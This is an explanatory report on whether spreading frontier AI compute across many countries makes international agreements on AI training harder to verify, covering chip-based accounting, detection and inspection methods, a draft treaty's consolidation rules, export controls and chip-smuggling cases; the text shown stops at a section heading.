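# Whether spreading frontier AI compute across many countries undermines verifiable international agreements

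## What would an agreement have to check, and where are the chips now?

Researchers in AI governance have proposed international agreements to monitor, cap or pause the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Each party (a state that has joined the agreement) would want evidence that the others were complying. Verification means gathering that evidence, mainly by detecting violations. It is separate from enforcement, which means punishing or stopping violators. In nuclear non-proliferation, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply and refers apparent violations to governments, which decide how to respond.

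Most proposals base verification on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes from chips, and the country where the chips are located is called the host state. Companies and governments are planning large chip installations in the Gulf, Europe, Australia and elsewhere. More host states might make an agreement that tracks chips harder to verify, or might make little difference if the new hosts cooperate.

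As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training is in force. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

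### Why proposals count chips

Training a model takes algorithms, data, electricity and chips, and a verifier could in principle track any of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips allow the least intrusive accounting. Algorithms and data are files, so they leave little for a verifier to find. Electricity is easy to meter, but homes and factories use it too, so tracking it would mean examining a lot of activity unrelated to AI. High-end AI chips have fewer other uses, and thousands of them are hard to overlook.

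The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that a seller or a government can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The supply chain is also very narrow, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the board. A verifier could therefore start a record for each chip at the factory and maintain a chain of custody, meaning a checked account of where the chip has been and who has held it, until the chip is destroyed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI hardware and models, puts the price at tens of thousands of dollars per chip in its *Topic Overview* (2026) and says demand exceeds supply. A few thousand chips therefore cost at least tens of millions of dollars, not including the building.

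This approach covers only "large-scale" use, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They suggest that a practical agreement might set its threshold far higher, perhaps at hundreds of thousands of chips. Verifying use below the threshold would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. As chips get faster and algorithms get more efficient, a given capability also needs fewer chips each year, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any rule on compute could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest systems while defences catch up.

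### What the verifier has to confirm

In the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, organisations confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A cluster is normally a set of AI chips networked to work together. The verifier must then confirm that the declared uses obey the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

A company could violate an agreement through either declared or undeclared uses of its chips. When declaring a use, it might lie, reporting one training run when its chips carried out another. It might also truthfully report a forbidden use and hope that nobody notices, for instance by listing training data that includes prohibited biological sequences. To hide a use, a company might declare its data center but leave out some of the chips' working time, and train a secret model during that time. Or it might use chips that it never declared,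 in a concealed facility or an unreported part of a known one.

A cheater needs only one of these routes, so Baker and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole regime by its weakest part. To use illustrative numbers, if a verifier would catch three kinds of cheating 95 percent of the time and hidden clusters 30 percent of the time, a rational cheater would build a hidden cluster, and the regime's detection rate would be about 30 percent. The estimate is rough because a cheater could also commit several small violations that add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold low enough to leave a margin for that. More host states could in principle weaken any part of the regime, but the search for undeclared clusters depends most directly on where a verifier can look.

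How much the verifier needs to know also depends on the rule, and a reporting rule requires the least. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider checks for that notice before granting access. The verifier needs to know which training runs are large enough to fall under the rule, who is behind them, and whether any went ahead without notice, but not whether the model is safe.

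A cap on training size requires the total for each run. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the run consumes, and a verifier can estimate it as follows:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

One Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40 percent of peak for 100 days give 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6, or about 3.5×10^25 FLOP. A thousand chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days. Ten groups of a thousand chips could also reach it in 100 days by working on the same model, if they lost no time to communication. A verifier therefore cannot determine the size of a training run from the size of a building. It has to know how long the chips worked and which of them worked on the same model. It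 can then compare the chips' working time with the total implied by the model's declared design and the amount of training data.

A pause on training is harder still to verify. Companies could keep using their chips to serve the models they already have, so the verifier would have to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model) on every large cluster, and be confident that nobody has a hidden one. Missing a training run would also be more serious than under a reporting rule, where it leaves a gap in a register. Under a pause, the missed run could be a breakout, in which a state leaves the limits and reaches a forbidden capability before others can respond. Baker and colleagues do not rank rules in this way, but the ranking follows from what each rule forbids. A world with many host states might support a reliable register of training runs but not a pause.

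### What "dispersed" can mean

People use "dispersed compute" for three different situations, which need separate names because they cause different problems.

- **Dispersal**, as used from here on, is the spread of large clusters over more countries. It adds governments whose consent a verifier needs.
- **Spread over more sites within a country** adds buildings to inspect, but no governments.
- **Distributed training** is the training of one model on chips at several separate sites. It can keep every single site below a threshold that the whole run exceeds. Baker and colleagues deal with this in their definitions, by counting chips under one entity's control as a single cluster even if they are in many locations.

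Any of these can happen without the others. A small country might host one very large cluster, and a company might split a training run between two buildings in Texas.

The country where a cluster is located is also only one of the countries that may have authority over its use. If an American company owns a data center in the United Arab Emirates and rents it to a French developer, the Emirates can admit inspectors or keep them out, and the United States can order the owner to hand over its records. France has authority over the developer, which knows best what the chips are training. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that such claims can overlap because a state may assert jurisdiction over conduct on its territory and over its own nationals and companies when they act abroad. They stress that a legal claim does not by itself give a state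 control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare where firms have their headquarters with where they operate, and likewise conclude that neither connection is enough to establish that a government is in control.

Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value was 56 percent. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, and investment is only a stand-in for compute. The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total, so the true American share may well be higher.

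Most frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks do not own the chips they train on. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American hardware and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI, US export controls still generally permitted Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, subject to some restrictions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported on December 4 that Washington had since tightened its policy on China and chips, so that permission may have been narrowed or withdrawn.

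An agreement that assigned duties by territory alone would miss a party that carried out a forbidden training run on a cluster rented in a country outside the agreement. An agreement that also bound each party's companies and developers, wherever they operate, would cover more cases, but somebody would still need to see what the chips were being used for.

### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18 percent in the rest of the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, whose October 2026 estimates are based on customs records. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported from the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share rises to about 18 percent if one counts chips without adjusting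 for how powerful they are, so analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing capacity.

An earlier count using a different method gives a similar result. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and less than 5 percent were in the European Union.

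Richardson and colleagues cite a much lower estimate, that the United States has 54 percent of the world's compute capacity. The figure comes from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), which measures the electrical load, in megawatts, of the computing equipment in all the large data centers that the biggest cloud and internet companies run. Much of that equipment stores files, hosts websites or handles email. Because a megawatt of ordinary servers counts for as much as a megawatt of the latest AI chips, the measure understates the AI compute of any country with an unusually large share of the AI chips. The 54 percent figure is reasonable for describing the cloud industry, but the Carnegie and Epoch AI figures are the relevant ones for an agreement about AI training.

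All of these numbers are least reliable for China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems. Customs records miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The national shares also don't isolate frontier training, since Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute goes to organizations other than the top developers.

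Within countries, the chips are already at many sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's July 2026 count of more than 60 giant AI data centers running or under construction, three of them in China. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of deployed AI compute. Most of the rest must be at sites that are smaller or that Epoch AI has not catalogued.

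Outside the United States and China, most of the large projects are still plans. President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but in August 2026 Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) still qualified its description of them with "if realized". France and Australia are planning gigawatt-scale projects, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories" in June 2025, but nobody had begun construction a year later.

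The United States' share of compute is rising, but this could change if American projects slow down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the Emirates, not counting any delay from the war in Iran. In their financial model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from first to fifth in the ranking of attractive locations, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition and shortages of grid connections are already delaying projects in some US states.

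Shares of world compute can also mislead, because an agreement would set its thresholds in absolute amounts. If 12 million H100-equivalents are 27 percent of deployed compute, the world has about 44 million, and a country with 0.1 percent of the total has 44,000. That is well above the "thousands" of chips in Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use, but below a threshold in the hundreds of thousands. The number of host states that matter to an agreement could therefore grow even while the American share rises, and how fast it grows will depend heavily on where negotiators set the threshold.

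## Are clusters in many countries harder to find and inspect?

Spreading clusters across more countries complicates inspection more than detection. Satellites can spot a very large data center without the host government's consent, but inspectors need that government to let them in. Outsiders need the host's help even to find small clusters, so the added difficulty depends mainly on how small a cluster the agreement covers.

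### Which checks depend on the number of countries

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centers, and groups them by whose cooperation they need. Five are national technical means, which a state can use without the observed state's consent. Three need access from the host state, and two need special features in the chips. The paper does not assess whether extra countries, sites or chips would hinder each method most, but its descriptions of the methods suggest answers.

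The national technical means are remote sensing, energy monitoring, financial intelligence, customs data and whistleblowers. How well remote sensing works, including satellite and infrared images, depends on the number and size of sites, and borders make little difference. Energy monitoring estimates computation from the electricity a site uses. Wasil and colleagues call it unproven in practice and say that detailed consumption data would be hard to get. Each new country therefore probably adds another grid whose data the verifier lacks. Financial intelligence is meant to detect large hardware purchases, but banking secrecy laws, which also differ by country, hinder it.

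Customs data may be more useful for finding clusters when chips are spread across many countries. Wasil and colleagues note that import records reveal less about countries that make their own components. Most of the new host states make no advanced AI chips, so they must import every one they install. The verifier would have to reconcile records from more countries, but those records would be better than the ones it has for China.

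Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably omit the people who build and maintain the data centers. More sites usually mean more staff who could report a violation. But protection against retaliation varies by country, and AI may reduce how many people a large project needs.

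The methods that need access are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. Only data center inspections clearly get harder as clusters spread across more countries and sites, because each host country has to agree and each site needs visits. Factory inspections don't, because fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Developer inspections take place where the company works, and a developer that rents clusters in ten countries may still do most of its work in one office.

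The last two methods, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, need agreement from the countries that make the chips. Once those countries agree, the main difficulty is the number of chips already in use without these features.

Data center inspection is the only one of the ten methods that needs permission from every host state. It is also hard to do without, because most of the other methods produce grounds for suspicion, such as an unexplained shipment or an unusually hot building, that someone then has to check in person.

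Scher and Thiergart similarly separate the two effects. Having chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial, while having them at fewer sites within a country reduces the number of facilities that need to be monitored and secured. They say both effects depend mainly on where the chips are, not on who owns or uses them.

### A draft rule that limits sites

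*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for reducing the number of sites. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Article V covers the consolidation of chips into fewer facilities, which would be declared and monitored.

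Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. The chips count as a set if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing capacity.

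Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must find all covered clusters in its jurisdiction and bring them into declared facilities. It must also submit a register of the chips, with their locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body.

The draft requires the facilities to be open to physical inspection. This could mean, for example, that inspectors can reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Parties also may not keep chips in too many places to monitor feasibly, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further.

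Mostly small clusters would need to move. Those with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to go into a manageable number of secure facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, under private ownership, once they had monitoring and security equipment.

Article V therefore limits sites separately for each party. It doesn't require chips to be in one country or a few. If 50 states each consolidated their chips into three facilities, inspectors would have 150 places to visit, which would not exceed any maximum in the draft.

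On paper, the draft limits how many governments can block an inspection. Challenge inspections, which inspectors conduct at short notice when they suspect a violation, need approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Other host states would have no vote, but inspectors would still need those states to let them into the country and the building.

### How small a cluster can a verifier find?

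Scher and colleagues estimate how easily a verifier could find clusters of different sizes and how quickly clusters of each size could reach the draft's two training thresholds. The last column shows when they would expect all clusters of that size to be registered.

| H100-equivalents | Can a verifier find it? | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registration target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
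| 100,000 | Yes, hard to hide | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two-year target for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120 days in Article V itself. Two years seems more realistic, because the authors expect these clusters to be hard to find.

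The times assume that chips run at 50 percent of their peak speed and use an 8-bit number format. In that format an H100 can perform nearly 2×10^15 operations per second, about twice its speed in the more precise 16-bit format. For 16 chips, the calculation is:

16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58×10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58×10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Somebody with 16 undeclared chips could pass the monitoring threshold in a week, but would need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the ban, which makes breaking it impractical. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit partly for this reason, and partly because enforcing a lower one would be even less feasible.

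Large clusters are easy to find mainly because of their size and power use. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and even public satellite images can show the transmission lines that supply such facilities. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart consider that too little to reveal the cluster.

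Scher and Thiergart were also more cautious about detection in general. They suggested that searches might be effective for data centers with more than 50,000 chips, whereas the 2025 draft says intelligence services can probably find clusters of around 10,000. Aaron Scher is the lead author of both documents. Both figures are untested judgments, so it would be unwise to build an agreement that depends on the lower one.

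The size of a cluster also affects who can find it. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. Where images don't help, the search relies on sales records, mandatory reporting and inspections. Domestic authorities can compel companies to report their chips, question technicians and send in the police. A foreign government can do little of this, so it has to judge whether the host searched thoroughly and reported honestly.

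Dispersal makes detection harder mainly when an agreement covers small clusters. The United States and China can look for very large clusters directly, in any number of countries. But if the agreement covers clusters of 17 chips, they have to trust, or somehow audit, a separate domestic search in every country with such clusters.

The threshold matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues' scope is thousands of chips or more, but by Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could break the draft's ban in 12 days. A regime with Baker and colleagues' scope might miss that run entirely. It would also have far fewer sites to inspect, and a country whose only AI hardware was a university cluster would not count as a host state.

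Scher and colleagues need the lower threshold because they want to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, rather than only oversee the newest systems. Dispersal is therefore a bigger problem for their agreement.

### Better algorithms make smaller clusters matter

Whatever threshold negotiators choose, it will become less protective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024, which found that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a training task needs 100,000 chips today, then at this rate the same task, over the same period, would need:

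- about 33,000 chips after one year
- about 11,000 after two years
- about 3,700 after three years

In three years, the cluster needed for the task would shrink from one that is hard to hide to one that a verifier might not find. After eight years, the task would need about 15 chips, which is below the limit in Article V.

The result depends heavily on the yearly gain. After three years, the task would still need 12,500 chips if the gain were twofold, but only 800 if it were fivefold. The threefold figure is also an average of past progress, which has sometimes come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress could speed up if AI systems take over AI research.

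Chips are also becoming about 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year, according to figures that Scher and Thiergart cite. They estimate that 5,000 H100s use 6 megawatts, so a cluster of 100,000 would use about 120 megawatts. Three years later, the same task would need 27 times less computation and about four times less energy per operation, so it would use only about 1.1 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes.

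These trends would increase the number of host states that matter even if nobody built another data center. Next year, a country with 44,000 H100-equivalents could complete a task in the same time that a 100,000-chip cluster needs this year. To slow this down, the draft agreement also restricts research on better training methods, but that restriction creates its own verification problems.

The problem is less serious for an agreement that only aims to oversee the best models at any time. Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so the most capable models may still come from the largest clusters. Verifiers could then keep watching those clusters and raise the threshold as they grew.

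### Following chips instead of buildings

Distributed training could also make small sites more important by letting developers combine them. However, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models, and that such runs would probably not catch up this decade.

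Baker and colleagues agree that this makes inspections for hidden clusters less reliable, but they argue that chain of custody and whistleblowers could still work when individual sites are small, because these methods rely on tracking chips and on people coming forward instead of on finding buildings. If violators could train dangerous models on thousands of consumer devices, tracking AI chips would no longer help. Whistleblowers still might, since so many people would probably have to take part.

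To check the chain of custody, Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could ask to see a random sample of chips. Suppose a register lists N chips and m of them, a small share, are missing. The verifier needs to check about 3N/m chips to have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one missing chip.

The world has roughly 44 million H100-equivalents. If each were a single chip, a verifier would need to check about 13,000 to detect the loss of 10,000, and about 130,000 to detect the loss of 1,000. These sample sizes don't depend on how many countries hold the chips. Checking 50 countries separately to the same standard would take about the same total number of checks, because each country's sample would shrink in proportion to its stock of chips. Extra countries would still add travel and negotiations over access.

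This only works for registered chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips already in circulation would be a challenge, though they think verifiers could trace many of them retroactively. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to trace.

### The nuclear comparison

Inspection is possible even when facilities are spread across many countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities around the world, according to Scher and colleagues.

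An agreement limited to very large clusters would cover far fewer sites. Epoch AI counted just over 60 giant AI data centers in July 2026, including those under construction. Even this would be too many for some existing arms control arrangements. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and at that rate it would take more than three years to visit 60 sites once.

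At a threshold near 10,000 chips, there might be hundreds of sites. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 8,000 H100s each. Most probably held few or no AI chips, but companies have built many more AI data centers since then.

A 16-chip threshold could cover far more sites. About 32 million H100-equivalents are outside the giant data centers that Epoch AI counted. Nobody knows exactly how they are distributed, but if each site had 1,000 on average, there would be 32,000 sites. Inspectors could not inspect each one the way they inspect a nuclear plant, which is why the draft agreement depends so heavily on consolidation.

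The comparison with nuclear inspections also fails for reasons unrelated to the number of sites. Nuclear material gives off radiation that instruments can detect, but Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips have no notable physical attributes and are hard to tell apart from other computers at a distance. The compute needed to reach a given AI capability also falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. And the nuclear agency has had decades to build its inspection system, while the draft agreement gives parties 120 days to find and declare their chips.

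Inspectors also need to learn more from an AI data center than from a store of nuclear material. The nuclear agency puts tamper-evident seals on containers, and an intact seal is good evidence that nobody has used the contents. AI chips under an agreement like this one would stay in use, running permitted models for customers. An inspector could confirm that every chip in a building is present and still not know whether anyone had used them for a forbidden training run over the past month.

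## What happens if a host state refuses to join or breaks the rules?

A host state can keep inspectors out by never joining the agreement, or it can join and then cheat. Either way, one such host might undo the work of many that cooperate. This risk is the strongest argument that dispersing compute makes agreements harder to verify.

Baker and colleagues think an agreement needs commitments from every state that hosts large-scale compute. A host state outside the agreement could use its chips for something the agreement forbids, or rent them to a party that wants to avoid the limits. That party could then open all its own data centers to inspectors while training a forbidden model abroad.

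### The weakest host

Baker and colleagues made their point about the weakest part of a regime when discussing types of cheating, but it also applies to countries. The calculation below extends their idea, using illustrative numbers.

Suppose ten countries host large clusters. In nine of them, a verifier would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a forbidden training run, and in the tenth only a 30 percent chance. A violator who picked a country at random would face an average of 84 percent. One who was free to choose would go to the tenth country:

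chance of detection = min(90%, 90%, …, 90%, 30%) = 30%

Raising the other nine countries to 99 percent would not change the minimum, and adding an eleventh host could not raise it. A new host at 95 percent would leave the minimum unchanged, while one at 20 percent would lower it.

The damage therefore comes from an uncooperative host, and having more hosts makes one more likely. If each host independently had a 5 percent chance of being uncooperative, the chance of at least one uncooperative host would be 40 percent with ten hosts and 79 percent with thirty. Governments don't decide independently of one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

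The result does not hold if violators cannot move chips or rent them across borders. A developer in one of the nine stricter countries would then face a 90 percent chance of detection, and the weak host would matter only for projects within its borders. The result also does not hold if the weak host has too few chips for the training run.

Even if a developer can rent compute abroad, it may leave evidence at home. If inspections of its offices had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing the project, the overall chance of detection would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.5), or 65 percent. That is much higher than the 30 percent chance without those inspections, but still lower than if the developer had stayed at home.

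Baker and colleagues mainly propose using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. Export controls limit the chips that other countries can buy. The authors don't specify the energy policy, but it presumably means making electricity easier to get in cooperative countries, giving companies less reason to build elsewhere. In the example, these measures would leave the tenth country with too few chips to be useful. The authors also suggest international dialogue and, if persuasion fails, the same penalties that parties might use against a violator, such as sanctions.

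### Renting chips across borders

The United States already tries to control who can rent its chips abroad. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the newest restrictions as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used.

The Commerce Department rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced AI chips are going to a data center that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

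The rule still applies after delivery. A data center that later starts renting to such companies needs a license, and a data center already renting to them has 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

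This resembles Baker and colleagues' remedy, except that the license depends mainly on who the customer is. A Chinese company might need a license to train a harmless model, while an American company could train a model that a future agreement would forbid. An agreement could use the same licensing system, but it would need to base licenses on what the customer does.

It can also be hard to identify the customer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Checking only the first buyer's address would miss this. Under the new rule, exporters and data centers are also supposed to look into indirect ownership, but each extra lease or sale adds another company to investigate,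 often in another country.

### Who is to blame?

Suppose a verifier discovers a forbidden training run in a data center. The cloud provider is from one country, the customer is from another, and the building is in a third. The provider might say it can't see what its customers run, and the host government might say it knew nothing. The customer's government might insist the company acted alone. Penalizing the wrong state would be unfair and could drive a compliant party out of the agreement.

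Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to determine who is responsible for a violation. The provider and the host government are closer to the chips than an international verifier, so they should usually notice a violation sooner. If the provider reports its customer, the customer is probably to blame. If the provider fails to report a violation it should have noticed, it may be complicit. The same test applies to a host government that does or doesn't report a company on its territory.

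One weakness of the reporting duty is that silence can also result from incompetence. A country with few AI experts might honestly miss a training run that the customer disguised as ordinary commercial work. The duty is a fair test only if the provider and the government have the tools to detect violations. It also doesn't bind a host state that never joined the agreement.

When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification and then investigate. It could then demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. Parties could also agree to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This has a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal can count as a sign that a state is hiding something.

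### Could a coalition manage without everyone?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that its draft agreement can work even if some countries don't join. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, along with countries that control important parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features of advanced chips.

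The coalition would use this control to keep chips away from non-parties. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agreement's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips to parties and deny sales to everyone else. Sales of chip-making equipment would face stricter rules, even between parties, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw. Non-parties could still rent chips located in party states, where inspectors would monitor their use, but the coalition could ban this rental too if necessary.

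To encourage countries to join, MIRI suggests offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters and helping poorer members with costs. The coalition could also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. Members would have to stop their citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, which would make it harder to move a project to a country that hadn't joined.

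If a state still pursued superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The draft permits military strikes as a last resort. These measures could target parties, non-parties and states that had withdrawn.

MIRI says that non-parties would be expensive to monitor, and could attract AI researchers or give parties a place to hide projects. It also considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Like Baker and colleagues, MIRI therefore wants every major host inside the agreement. They disagree mostly about countries with smaller stocks of chips.

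Scher and colleagues also doubt that the two leading powers, the United States and China, could ignore everyone else. They estimated in 2025 that if only these two stopped and didn't enforce the halt globally, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Chips that are already out there

Cutting off new sales does not remove the chips a non-party already has. MIRI expects those chips to break down or become obsolete, and Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years.

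Better algorithms could outpace this decline, and the draft's restrictions on research wouldn't bind non-parties. If half of a country's chips failed over three years while algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the remaining chips could still do about 13 times as much work as the original stock did at the start.

Smuggling also undermines control of new chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by 2025, a range that overlaps with Epoch AI's estimate. Criminal cases from 2026 give some idea of the methods and quantities, although many of the allegations have yet to reach trial.

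In March, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer over at least $2.5 billion worth of technology allegedly smuggled to China (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes how the group allegedly deceived inspectors. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say the team was looking at nonworking dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, people in the scheme allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. One defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, and a Super Micro co-founder pleaded not guilty.

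In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a smuggling case involving 130 servers with advanced chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes says 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. If each held the usual eight chips, and the chips were only as fast as H100s, those 74 servers could exceed the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP limit in about 20 days. In October, US authorities arrested a California business owner for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

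These cases show that governments enforce chip controls, but that large shipments can still get through. They are particularly worrying for inspections, because an inspector who only counted servers and read labels could have approved the dummies. Inspectors would need to test at least a sample of the chips.

The cases are weaker evidence against the coalition itself because the smugglers were supplying China, the target of today's controls. In MIRI's plan, China would be a founding member with its own reasons to stop illegal sales. Smugglers would lose their largest known market, although they could still sell to other countries.

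### If China makes its own chips

MIRI argues that if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, other countries would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. This seems plausible because so few companies can make the essential equipment and components.

China is the important exception. MIRI says that China's progress in copying the foreign supply chain is slow, while Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already produces some notable AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had obtained about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from domestic factories and legal imports by the end of 2025. Less than a tenth of that would be enough for a cluster of 100,000. Chinese designers may also use factories abroad, and the new US rule tightens checks on foreign manufacturers that serve companies from certain countries.

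If China stayed outside the agreement, export controls could slow its AI development but not prevent it. If China joined, inspectors would need access to its chip factories, and the draft agreement would require production to stop wherever they couldn't track the output.

China could also join and later leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which a withdrawing state must give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The other parties probably could not force China or the United States to do this.

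Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters. The powers could also place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. In that arrangement, dispersal would make the agreement easier to enforce.

### Would the coalition act?

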